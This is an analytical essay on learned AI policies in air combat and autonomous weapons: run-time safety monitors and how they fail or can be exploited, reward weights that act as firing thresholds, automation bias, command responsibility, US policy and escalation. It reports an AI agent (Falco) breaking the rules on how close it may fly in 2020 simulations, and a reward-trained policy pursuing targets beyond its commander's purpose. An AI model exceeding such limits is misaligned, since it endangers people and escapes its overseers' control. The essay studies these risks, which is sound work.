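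Early in the flight tests, pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. To use invented numbers, the rule might allow 300 feet per second at 3,000 feet and 150 at 1,500. Engineers built the pilots' rule into the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but it gives no figures. Training with the rule made a dangerous approach less likely but could not block one as a monitor would.

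TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes an official in a DARPA video as saying that the agents broke no training rules during the test campaign. That is a clear improvement on the simulated fights of 2020, when Falco routinely flew closer to its opponent than the rules allow. But the public accounts don't include the number of safety trips or of fights that ended early, so they don't show how often an agent came close to a violation. If the campaign consisted of the 21 flights reported for the programme, a clean record would still be compatible with a violation rate of about 13 per cent of flights.

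### Can the learned part remain a black box?

The argument for run-time assurance is that nobody has to understand the learned controller if people can state its limits and software can check them in time. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor's safety proof does not get harder as the controller grows more complex. Engineers also don't have to repeat the proof after retraining. This solves part of the testing problem, since a new policy needs new trials of its tactics but can keep the old proof that it will stay above 10,000 feet. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller, even with a monitor.

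The proof relies on an accurate model of the aircraft. If the F-16 in the example could pull only 4 g because of damage or a heavy load, it would lose about 1,290 feet instead of 1,070 and dip just below the limit despite the buffer. A larger buffer would cover this case but put more airspace off limits.

The monitor also needs correct measurements. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can fail together with the controller if both use the same corrupted camera images or map. Similarly, a faulty navigation system could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers added checks that stop it from activating when a supporting system has failed. The pilot then has no automatic protection, and an uncrewed aircraft would need another backup.

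Even a correct monitor can be too cautious. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that such systems assess the main controller by what the backup could do next. In the example, a policy that already had its wings level and was about to pull up at 7 g would need only about 440 feet. The monitor would interrupt it more than 600 feet too early because its calculation is based on a roll and a 5 g pull. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to find better moments to switch, which left their experimental controller in control for longer than existing methods did.

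Other aircraft are harder to avoid than the ground because they can change course. An opponent turning at 7 g can be about 450 feet from its predicted position after two seconds and 1,800 feet after four. To guarantee separation, the monitor would have to allow for everywhere the opponent could reach, but in a dogfight the agent is supposed to get close. At their closest in the 2023 fights, the X-62A and the F-16 may have been only about 0.6 seconds from the 1,000-foot limit. Singletary and colleagues leave avoidance of other aircraft to future work.

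The backup itself may be dangerous in combat. Level flight with a safety pilot in control is a good outcome on a test range, but in a fight, an enemy who knows the altitude limit can force the aircraft down towards it and wait for the standard pull-up, much as a pilot could exploit a scripted agent's "flare" response.

A policy can lose a fight without breaking any limit. An aircraft that circles at 15,000 feet until someone shoots it down never violates the altitude limit. Run-time assurance can therefore guard against a specific accident, such as hitting the ground, without anyone understanding the policy, but it cannot show whether the policy's tactics are good.

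### Limits that no sensor can check

An altitude monitor needs a measurement and a threshold, but there is no equivalent for surrender. A soldier with raised hands may be giving up, signalling to a comrade or climbing a wall, and the difference depends on his intention and the situation around him. The backup would be simple, because the weapon could hold its fire, but it is hard to determine when to use it.

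An image recogniser could estimate whether someone was surrendering, but the safeguard would then depend on another learned system with its own unknown failures. If it recognised 95 per cent of surrenders, it would miss ten out of 200. A more sensitive setting would miss fewer but would also prevent fire on more people who were still fighting, and some of them might learn to imitate the signals used to detect surrender.

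Whether a manoeuvre looks like an attack depends on the people watching it. The same turn towards a foreign aircraft 20 miles away may seem routine during an exercise and threatening the day after a shooting. Designers can replace a rule against threatening manoeuvres with limits that a monitor can enforce reliably, such as a minimum distance from a border or a ban on pointing a targeting radar at certain aircraft. The other side may still feel threatened by an aircraft that obeys these limits.

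Rules of engagement contain both kinds of limit, so software can enforce some parts much better than others.

| Instruction | What software can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enter this area | Position on a map | Little, if navigation works |
| Fire only after approval | Whether a valid approval arrived | Whether the situation has changed since |
| Fire only at identified enemies | Radar data, identification replies, image matches | Whether the identification is right |
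| Fire in response to hostile intent | Speed, heading, use of targeting radar | What the other crew means to do |
| Do not attack anyone who is surrendering | A few signals chosen in advance | Whether the person is surrendering |

Giving a policy the rules as an input is weaker than enforcing them. Centaur's inputs include rules of engagement, but a network can still violate rules it receives. A monitor between the policy and the weapon could block every shot outside a permitted area, regardless of the policy's output.

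For instructions that are harder to measure, such a monitor would have the same problem as Patriot in 2003. A monitor that allowed launches only against tracks classified as anti-radiation missiles would have allowed the shot at the Tornado, because Patriot had misclassified the aircraft as one.

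## Human command when the tactics are learned

The captain of an Aegis ship can read the ship's doctrine statements before approving them, and the crew can switch to a different set in seconds. A squadron commander whose aircraft fly on a learned policy has nothing comparable to read. The commander still decides whether to launch, where the aircraft may go and perhaps whether they may fire. But how much risk the aircraft take, and how readily they shoot at a doubtful target, depend on a reward formula that engineers chose months or years earlier.

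### Where people can decide

A person can control such a weapon at four points, which differ in timing and in how much they leave to the policy.

| Decision | When | What the person controls | What the policy still determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a shot | Seconds or minutes before it | Whether to fire at this target | How the aircraft got there and when it asks |
| Supervising an engagement | During the fight | Whether the fight continues | Every move that nobody stops in time |
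| Setting the mission's limits | Hours or days before | Area, duration and permitted targets | Everything inside the limits |
| Choosing the reward function | Months or years before | What the agent pursues, and at what price | How the agent pursues it |

Only the last of these decisions shapes the tactics, and it is the one furthest from the battle. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines two terms that cover part of this difference. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and "controllability" is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. Choosing a reward function is a way of steering, while a pilot who can switch the system off has control. A force could have a lot of steerability and very little controllability, or the reverse.

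In the Gripen flights of 2025, the pilot stayed in the loop for weapons. Centaur did all the manoeuvring and gave the pilot what Helsing calls "fire commands", which the pilot could ignore. In the F-16 flights that DARPA announced in July 2026, the pilot was on the loop, watching the agent fly and able to take over.

Approving each shot gives a pilot more authority over the use of force than watching the agent does, but the agent still shapes the choice by flying the aircraft. It might fly to a position that offers a good shot at the enemy but will give the enemy a good shot ten seconds later. A pilot who declines to fire is then in danger, in a position the pilot might not have chosen. Centaur's missiles were simulated, so pilots risked nothing by accepting a bad cue, and the flights are poor evidence of how carefully pilots would check such cues in war.

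The requirement for approval can also be easy to remove. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some American weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy. Their hardware and software could already operate without approval.

### A reward weight as a rule of engagement

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for hitting a hostile target, loses L points for hitting any other, and gets nothing for holding its fire. If p is the probability that the target is hostile, the best policy follows from a short calculation:

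```
expected reward for firing  = p × 1 − (1 − p) × L
expected reward for holding = 0

fire if   p − (1 − p)L > 0
          p(1 + L)     > L
          p            > L / (1 + L)
```

| L | The agent fires when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

If a target is hostile with probability 0.95 and L is 1, firing is worth 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90 points, so the agent fires. If L is 99, firing is worth 0.95 − 4.95, or −4.0 points, so the agent holds fire. An order to fire only when "reasonably certain" serves the same purpose, but L is more exact because it specifies how many correct kills would make up for one mistaken one.

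Training pushes a network towards behaving as if it looked up L and worked through this formula, though it does neither. Even after training, its behaviour may not fully match the formula.

Other parts of the reward also change the threshold. The designers might subtract C points whenever the agent holds its fire and the target turns out to be hostile, since an enemy who escapes may destroy something. The agent should then fire when p exceeds L/(1 + L + C). With L at 99 and C at 100, the threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.495. An engineer who added this penalty because the agent fired too rarely would have halved the probability it requires before firing, even though L stayed the same.

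The threshold also depends on when the agent receives the penalty. Suppose it gets its point at launch but receives the penalty only when the missile hits, five seconds later. With the discounting that PHANG-MAN's lower-level policies used, a penalty of 99 would count as about 8, and the threshold would fall to 0.89.

The threshold also depends on the mix of hostile and friendly aircraft in the simulator. A hostile aircraft might be 200 times as likely as a friendly one to produce a certain radar picture. If half the aircraft in training are hostile, a target with this picture is hostile with probability 0.995, and an agent with L at 99 learns to fire. If only one aircraft in 50 is hostile in the actual war, the probability falls to 0.80, and one in five of these shots would hit a friendly aircraft. Patriot crews faced a similar imbalance in 2003, when nearly every aircraft in the sky belonged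 to the coalition.

To learn the agent's real rule of engagement, a commander would therefore have to ask about L, the other penalties, their timing and the mix of simulated traffic.

### Who sets the weight, and who can read it

In the published research, engineers set the weights, sometimes on pilots' advice. PHANG-MAN's reward had no L, because the only other aircraft in its simulator was the enemy. It did contain a judgement about risk, since the selector's reward weighted hits taken and hits given equally. Leaving aside the smaller terms, a fight at even odds was therefore worth the same as no fight.

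Kar and colleagues trained an agent that gained 200 points for hitting the enemy and lost 500 for being hit. With those rewards, a duel was worth fighting only if the agent's chance of winning was above 71 per cent (500/700). An officer might accept worse odds when defending a city or insist on better ones on a routine patrol, but the agent would need retraining to act on either preference.

Anyone with the training code can read L, but someone with only the trained network can't, because L is not one of the numbers in it. Testers could estimate the threshold by showing the agent thousands of simulated tracks, some clear and some doubtful, and noting where it starts to fire. Their estimate would hold for tracks like the ones they used.

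Developers could give commanders some choice by training several policies with different weights, such as one for peacetime patrols and another for open war. They could also supply the rules of engagement as an input, as Helsing does with Centaur, though the network may not follow them. Or they could take the decision to fire away from the policy, so that one component estimates p and a written rule permits a shot only when p is above a threshold the commander sets. The commander can read the threshold, change it in seconds and sign for it, much as an Aegis captain does with doctrine. This still depends on a good estimate of p, and an estimator trained on the wrong mix of traffic would give 0.995 when the true value was 0.80.

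If L acts as a rule of engagement, someone with the authority to issue such rules should approve it. An obvious candidate in the United States is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027. But the command's mission statement, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly. It doesn't make anyone responsible for what the systems learn to pursue.

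### How well people supervise

In DARPA's plan for air combat, the agent flies the dogfight while the pilot manages the wider battle. The pilot can't manage the battle while constantly watching the agent, but has to watch it some of the time to catch its mistakes. DARPA therefore wanted pilots' trust in the agent to match its reliability, which researchers call calibrated trust.

The physical reactions recorded in the L-29 flights are an indirect measure of trust, since hard turns can raise a pilot's heart rate as well as distrust. In late January 2023, the Air Force Test Pilot School ran a simulator event to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. According to DARPA, further flights in the X-62A were to follow later that year. Its announcement describes the method but gives no results, so it is not evidence that pilots' trust was well calibrated.

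There is better evidence for the opposite problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The clearest military case is the Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had trained to trust the system. But one disaster can't show how common the bias is, and the crews lacked the information they needed to dispute the machine's output.

In an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), about 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task set in a national-security context, with advice from a person or from an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators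 worse supervisors. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and a trained crew under attack may behave differently.

Part of the bias may be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 shots, of which 990 are right. Its supervisor blocks five of the ten bad shots but also mistakenly blocks 5 per cent of the good ones, or about 50, so roughly ten of every eleven interventions are wrong. Colleagues will notice the missed opportunities, and the supervisor will probably learn to interfere less. This pressure grows as the agent improves, and the supervisor will be out of the habit of looking for the mistakes that remain.

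Time also limits what supervision can achieve. Ernest and Cohen put human visual reaction time at 0.15 to 0.30 seconds, but that covers only the response to a simple signal, and judging whether a shot is justified takes longer. In the head-on passes of the AlphaDogfight Trials, the aircraft crossed the firing zone in about two seconds, during which Lockheed Martin's agent could set its controls 100 times. A supervisor who needs three seconds to understand what is happening can't approve the shots in that pass, though they can end the next one.

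Pilots have more time in fights beyond visual range. Two aircraft 40 miles apart and closing at 3,000 feet per second will meet in about 70 seconds. If the pilot has to fire before the distance falls to 20 miles, that leaves 35 seconds to consider a cue like Centaur's. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still got it wrong, so even this much time helps only someone who has independent information to check.

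One person may soon have to supervise several aircraft. In 2024, the US Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-enabled uncrewed aircraft (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). DARPA expects human pilots to command teams of them. If four aircraft each send one cue during the same 35 seconds, the pilot has under nine seconds for each cue, even when not also flying.

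### Does responsibility need foresight?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody could fairly hold manufacturers or operators responsible for a learning machine whose behaviour they could not predict. Applied to military command, the argument goes like this:

1. Commanders are responsible for a weapon's effects only as far as they could have foreseen them.
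2. Learned policies reduce what commanders can foresee.
3. Commanders are therefore less responsible for what such weapons do.

The first premise is too simple. A driver who shuts his eyes can't foresee whom he will hit, but we blame him more for it. Ignorance excuses people only when they could not reasonably have learned more or held off acting. Under international criminal law, commanders can similarly be liable for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about. An officer who sends an untested policy over a city is responsible for taking that risk, even if no one could have foreseen the particular accident.

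The second premise is right about individual manoeuvres but only sometimes about effects. Nobody can read a network the way they can read written rules, but testers may know how often it fails better than a Patriot crew knew how often their system's written rules failed.

Defenders of learned weapons rightly point out that human subordinates are opaque too, since a colonel cannot inspect a lieutenant's brain, so opacity alone does not remove a commander's responsibility. But the colonel can ask the lieutenant what he would do in a given situation, and the answer is usually a fair guide. The lieutenant can also call back when an order stops making sense. Human subordinates also make different mistakes from one another. If 20 pilots each have an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly attacking a certain kind of civilian aircraft, on average one will do so, whereas 20 drones that share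 a policy with that flaw may all do so on the same day.

Another reply is that armies already delegate tactics deliberately through mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, while leaving them to work out how. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose. Suppose a commander orders four aircraft to keep enemy bombers away from a bridge until a convoy has crossed, and the convoy crosses early. A human flight leader can see that the job is done and go home. A policy trained with a reward for shooting down bombers will keep pursuing bombers until someone recalls it. Commanders can delegate to such a policy responsibly only if they know what training rewarded and can judge how well that fits their purpose.

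The third reply is that foreseeing outcomes may be enough. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land, but knows how widely shells scatter and is responsible for deciding whether to fire near a village. A commander who knew that a policy attacked the wrong target in one in 10,000 engagements could make the same kind of decision without knowing how it would maneuver.

This reply works in principle, but the commander would need a failure rate from thousands of realistic trials, and none of the flight programmes has published anything close to that. An enemy can also look for the situations in which a policy fails, whereas studying artillery doesn't make its shells scatter more widely.

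A commander who cannot predict what a weapon with learned tactics will do is still responsible for using it, because that uncertainty is a reason to hold the weapon back or restrict it to situations where mistakes would do little harm. But more people share the responsibility, since those who chose the reward, built the simulator and approved the tests all shaped the tactics. The danger is that so many people share the blame that no one has to answer for anything. Even when Patriot missile systems, which followed written rules, shot down a Tornado and an F/A-18, Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and disciplined nobody for the F/A-18. Requiring a named person to sign for the reward function, as a captain signs for doctrine, would at least give investigators somewhere to start.

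### American policy in December 2026

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to make sure that the people using a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet this standard by setting an area and a time limit for a weapon that has passed its tests, since the standard does not require a person to approve each shot. It applies both to weapons that follow written rules and to those that use learned policies.

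Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the services field it. The main exceptions depend on how a weapon is used. For example, a supervised system that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles needs no senior review. On a plain reading, a learned policy could therefore replace the rules in a gun like Phalanx without that review. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and these probably include an aircraft whose learned policy does all the manoeuvring, as long as it engages only targets that a person has selected. Other testing and purchasing rules would still apply in both cases.

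Some provisions affect learned systems more than hand-written ones. The department's principles for AI require "traceable" methods that the relevant staff understand, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Developers must also make AI in weapons resistant to adversarial attack and spoofing. But these provisions apply to "AI", which can include hand-written software, and none of the principles mentions reward functions.

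An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. It is hard to say when retraining changes them that much. One more day of training changes most of the numbers in a network but may hardly change its behaviour, while changing L from 99 to 9 alters one number in the training code and lets the agent fire at far more doubtful targets. Reviewers would do better to compare how the old and new versions behave in the same tests than to count changes in the software. A programme that updates its agents within hours would have to decide each time whether the new version still fits the approval.

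Outsiders can't easily tell how the review process works. Human Rights Watch knew of no system that had gone through senior review by 2019, and in late 2023 DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon was still silent about its reviews. A US Government Accountability Office survey published in October 2026 gives a rare look at how the AI principles are applied. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials from ten military AI projects answered it. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But monitoring matters because it is how a force would notice that a learned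 policy had met situations its tests left out.

Pentagon policy seems to be moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible if the chapter describes the future and the official was describing the present. Even then, the official's claim is true only if Patriot's automatic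 mode doesn't count as AI.

Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update might shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and the Senate draft's prospects were uncertain.

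### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention software, so it does not distinguish scripted rules from learned policies. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

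Reviewing a learned policy differs from reviewing a written rule. A lawyer can read the new threshold when programmers widen a Patriot-style classification rule, and ask which civilian aircraft would meet it, but has to rely on tests and the testers' choice of situations when developers retrain a policy. It is also unclear when retraining creates a "new" weapon, since the aircraft and its missiles stay the same but the decisions about using them may change.

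Pressure for speed makes this harder. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, starting once reviewers have the information they need (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Ten days may well be enough for a rule-based gun, but for one that uses a learned policy, the time limit matters less than whether the information includes the reward function and realistic test results, and whether someone recognises a retrained policy as a material change.

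### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

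Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, saw the result as another two years of delay.

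The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, whether or not they use AI (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). They therefore cover weapons that follow learned policies as well as those that follow written rules. This is useful because a state can't escape a future treaty by relabelling its software.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has come closest to proposing a separate standard for learned systems. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. The effect of banning unpredictable weapons would depend on how negotiators define "unpredictable". If operators must be able to explain each action, most neural networks would fail. If operators must know how often a weapon attacks the wrong target under realistic conditions, a well-tested learned policy could pass, while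 the Patriot of 2003 might fail even though all its rules were written down.

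## Escalation: what learned tactics could do in a crisis

A weapon that never attacks the wrong target can still start a war its government wanted to avoid. An action can be escalatory if either side sees it that way, even when the side that took it thought it was minor. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation.

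A state that escalates deliberately knows it is crossing a threshold and expects to gain from it. In the First World War, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare hoping to cripple the British economy, despite the risk that neutral countries would join its enemies.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate action has an unintended effect on the opponent. In 1950, UN forces pushed into North Korea after American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to signal that it would fight, but too subtly, and its entry prolonged the war by two years. More recent research suggests that China's threshold was the 38th parallel, although historians had long assumed that China was provoked by the advance towards its border, much further north.

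Accidental escalation starts with an unintended act. On 24 August 1940, for example, a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

A learned policy fits awkwardly into this scheme. Suppose an officer sends an uncrewed fighter on patrol and it turns sharply towards a foreign aircraft. The officer did not intend the turn, but nothing malfunctioned, and the software did what its training had made likely. The officer's government might call the turn an accident, but the other side would have little reason to believe this if the fighter was working properly.

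### Fights that end before leaders hear of them

Two aircraft can finish a fight in less than a minute, while a government may need minutes to learn about it and hours to choose a response. Some people therefore worry that weapons could escalate a conflict before any politician can intervene. This could happen only if the weapons keep fighting after the first clash and the exchanges do not die down by themselves.

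Suppose two sides exchange blows every two minutes and their governments need ten minutes to order a halt (these numbers are invented). That leaves time for five blows. If each is 1.5 times as strong as the one before, the fifth is about five times as strong as the first. If each is 0.8 times as strong, the fifth is about 41 per cent as strong as the first. Faster weapons allow more exchanges before a halt, but whether the fighting grows depends on how strong each reply is compared with the blow before it.

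The speed comes from automation, with or without learning. An Aegis ship in Auto-Special mode follows written rules and fires within seconds. Learning adds to the problem mainly because it lets forces automate tasks that are hard to script, such as dogfighting. Even then, a policy that flies one aircraft cannot call up reserves, and the aircraft will soon run out of missiles or fuel. The danger would be greater if a force also let software decide how many more aircraft to send. Leaders can reduce the danger by setting limits in advance, such as a ban on pursuing an opponent across a border, which a run-time monitor can enforce.

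### Policies that have never met

Each country trains its policies against opponents it creates itself, including copies of those policies in self-play, and keeps the results secret. Two rival policies may therefore interact for the first time in a crisis, and their combined behaviour may surprise both countries.

Even simple programs can interact badly. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to set the price of the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until one of them passed $23 million. Each rule made some sense for its seller, and the prices rose only because the two rules were combined.

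Anyone who had seen both pricing rules could have predicted the result with one multiplication. To predict how two neural networks would interact, an analyst would have to run them against each other, but neither side has the other's network. Training against a varied league of opponents helps, but the league contains only opponents that the developers thought of or could generate.

An unexpected interaction need not be violent, though. Two policies might circle each other until their fuel runs low. The adversarial policies that beat KataGo show how badly a strong program can play against a strange opponent, but their developers trained them to find KataGo's weaknesses, and a chance encounter is less likely to expose one. The public evidence doesn't show how likely violence is, because none of the flight tests described earlier set one country's learned policy against another's.

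### Reading intent from a turn

Crews judge what a foreign aircraft is about to do partly from how it flies. Some of the manoeuvres in the X-62A's missile-evasion tests looked unfamiliar even to a fighter pilot who took part. A foreign crew that saw something similar near a border would have no experience to compare it with. The argument for a higher risk of escalation is that the crew may mistake the manoeuvre for an attack and respond.

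Suppose that during a crisis, one in ten approaching aircraft has been sent to attack, and that attackers turn sharply towards a patrol half the time. Human pilots on routine flights do so 1 per cent of the time, but a certain learned policy does so 20 per cent of the time. After seeing a sharp turn, a patrol that assumed humans were flying the routine flights would put the chance of an attack at about 85 per cent. If the policy were flying them, the real chance would be about 22 per cent.

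```
chance of attack after the turn, human pilot:
   0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01)  ≈  0.85

chance of attack after the turn, learned policy:
   0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.20)  ≈  0.22
```

A crew that judged the policy by human habits would overestimate the danger almost fourfold. The numbers are invented. Crews could correct this kind of error, because after enough encounters they would learn that this type of aircraft often turns that way. But the turn would then give them less warning of a real attack.

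Governments also misread each other when no machines are involved. *Regional Net Assessment* (2014) reports on a simulated war over islands and sea lanes in East Asia. The Chinese side carefully avoided American forces, not realising that its other attacks were already enough to bring the United States into the war. The United States then struck the Chinese mainland, crossing China's own red line.

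The problem may be worse when one side tries to back down. A pilot can speak on the radio or understand that an opponent who turns for home wants to leave. A policy that observes only positions and speeds has no input for the opponent's intent. Turning away also exposes the aircraft's tail, and PHANG-MAN's "control zone" policy earned its highest position reward when it was directly behind its opponent.

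### Training that gives no value to peace

An agent that trains only on battles never experiences the benefit of avoiding one. A small game illustrates the possible consequences. Its numbers are invented, and it does not model any real weapon.

Two armed aircraft, A and B, meet in a crisis. Each can shoot or hold its fire, without knowing what the other will do. Training treats the meeting as a zero-sum duel, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If one shoots and the other holds its fire, the shooter gets +0.4 and the other gets −0.4. If both shoot or both hold their fire, each gets 0. In each cell, A's score comes first.

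| | B holds | B shoots |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −0.4, +0.4 |
| A shoots | +0.4, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

If B holds, A gets 0.4 by shooting and 0 by holding. If B shoots, A gets 0 by shooting and −0.4 by holding. Shooting is therefore better for A by 0.4 in both cases, and the same is true for B. Training would push both policies towards shooting, although they would score just as well if neither fired.

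Now suppose that any shot, whoever fires it, also costs both sides 1, because it may start a war.

| | B holds | B shoots |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 | −1.4, −0.6 |
| A shoots | −0.6, −1.4 | −1, −1 |

Mutual restraint is now stable. If B holds, A would lose 0.6 by shooting and nothing by holding. But mutual shooting is stable too, because against a B that shoots, A gets −1 by shooting back and −1.4 by holding. A's best choice depends on q, the probability that B will shoot:

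```
value of shooting = −0.6 × (1 − q) − 1.0 × q  =  −0.6 − 0.4q
value of holding  =    0 × (1 − q) − 1.4 × q  =  −1.4q

shoot if q > 0.6
```

The misreading in the previous example could therefore decide the outcome. A crew that interpreted the sharp turn as if a human had made it would put the chance of attack at 0.85 and shoot first, while a crew that knew how the policy usually behaves would put it at 0.22 and hold fire.

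If the added cost is below 0.4, shooting remains the better choice whatever the other side does. A cost of 4 would raise the threshold for shooting from 0.6 to 0.9.

The order of training could also matter. In self-play, an untrained policy that shoots half the time faces a copy that does the same. Since 0.5 is below the threshold, training would move both towards restraint. A policy already trained to shoot in pure combat would face a copy that nearly always shoots, so it would keep shooting even after engineers added the penalty for war. If only A's designers include that penalty, B still does better by shooting, and A's best reply is to shoot as well.

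When a learned dogfighting policy flies patrols in a crisis, its manoeuvres can alarm the other side even if a person approves every shot. Defenders of learned tactics can argue that governments decide whether to go to war, so the policy's training doesn't need to cover diplomacy. That argument is good if the force uses the policy only in a war already under way, but weaker for crisis patrols.

For patrols, designers can reward restraint, as the second version of the game does. They would then have to put a number on how harmful a war would be. A shot fired on a quiet patrol may do far more political damage than one fired on the tenth day of fighting. Setting this number, like setting the other reward weights, is a judgement that engineers have no special authority to make.

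### People in command of imaginary machines

Most evidence on these arguments comes from games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, reports on a wargame set in a future East Asia, where China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. An article by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020) recounts the game move by move.

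It began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with little effect. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous, and China only watched. China's AI system then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move the American players saw no point in. After the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.

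When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The allies withdrew their ships with some damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers.

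Wong and colleagues concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, however, the main steps seem to have resulted more from misjudged intentions than from lack of time. The allies decided for themselves to sink the submarine, and China may have thought its attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk because they killed nobody. The game therefore supports the argument about reading intent better than the argument about speed, but even that support is mixed because the blockade confused the American players without provoking them.

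RAND's analysis also compared who made the decisions with who was in danger. The United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines at the front. This made escalation less likely, because people could intervene and fewer lives were at risk. China left many decisions to AI while people crewed its submarine. But the allies' more cautious arrangement also left them reacting to China's moves.

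This was one exploratory game, and the players had to imagine how the machines would behave. Its results are better evidence of how people might respond to autonomous weapons than of what a learned policy would do.

Three years later, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a controlled experiment. In *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played a state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and the other did not know what those capabilities were. In the opening round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure.

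The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, and none relied on military action alone. The group without the estimate used diplomacy more, and its members wanted both sides to understand each other's AI better.

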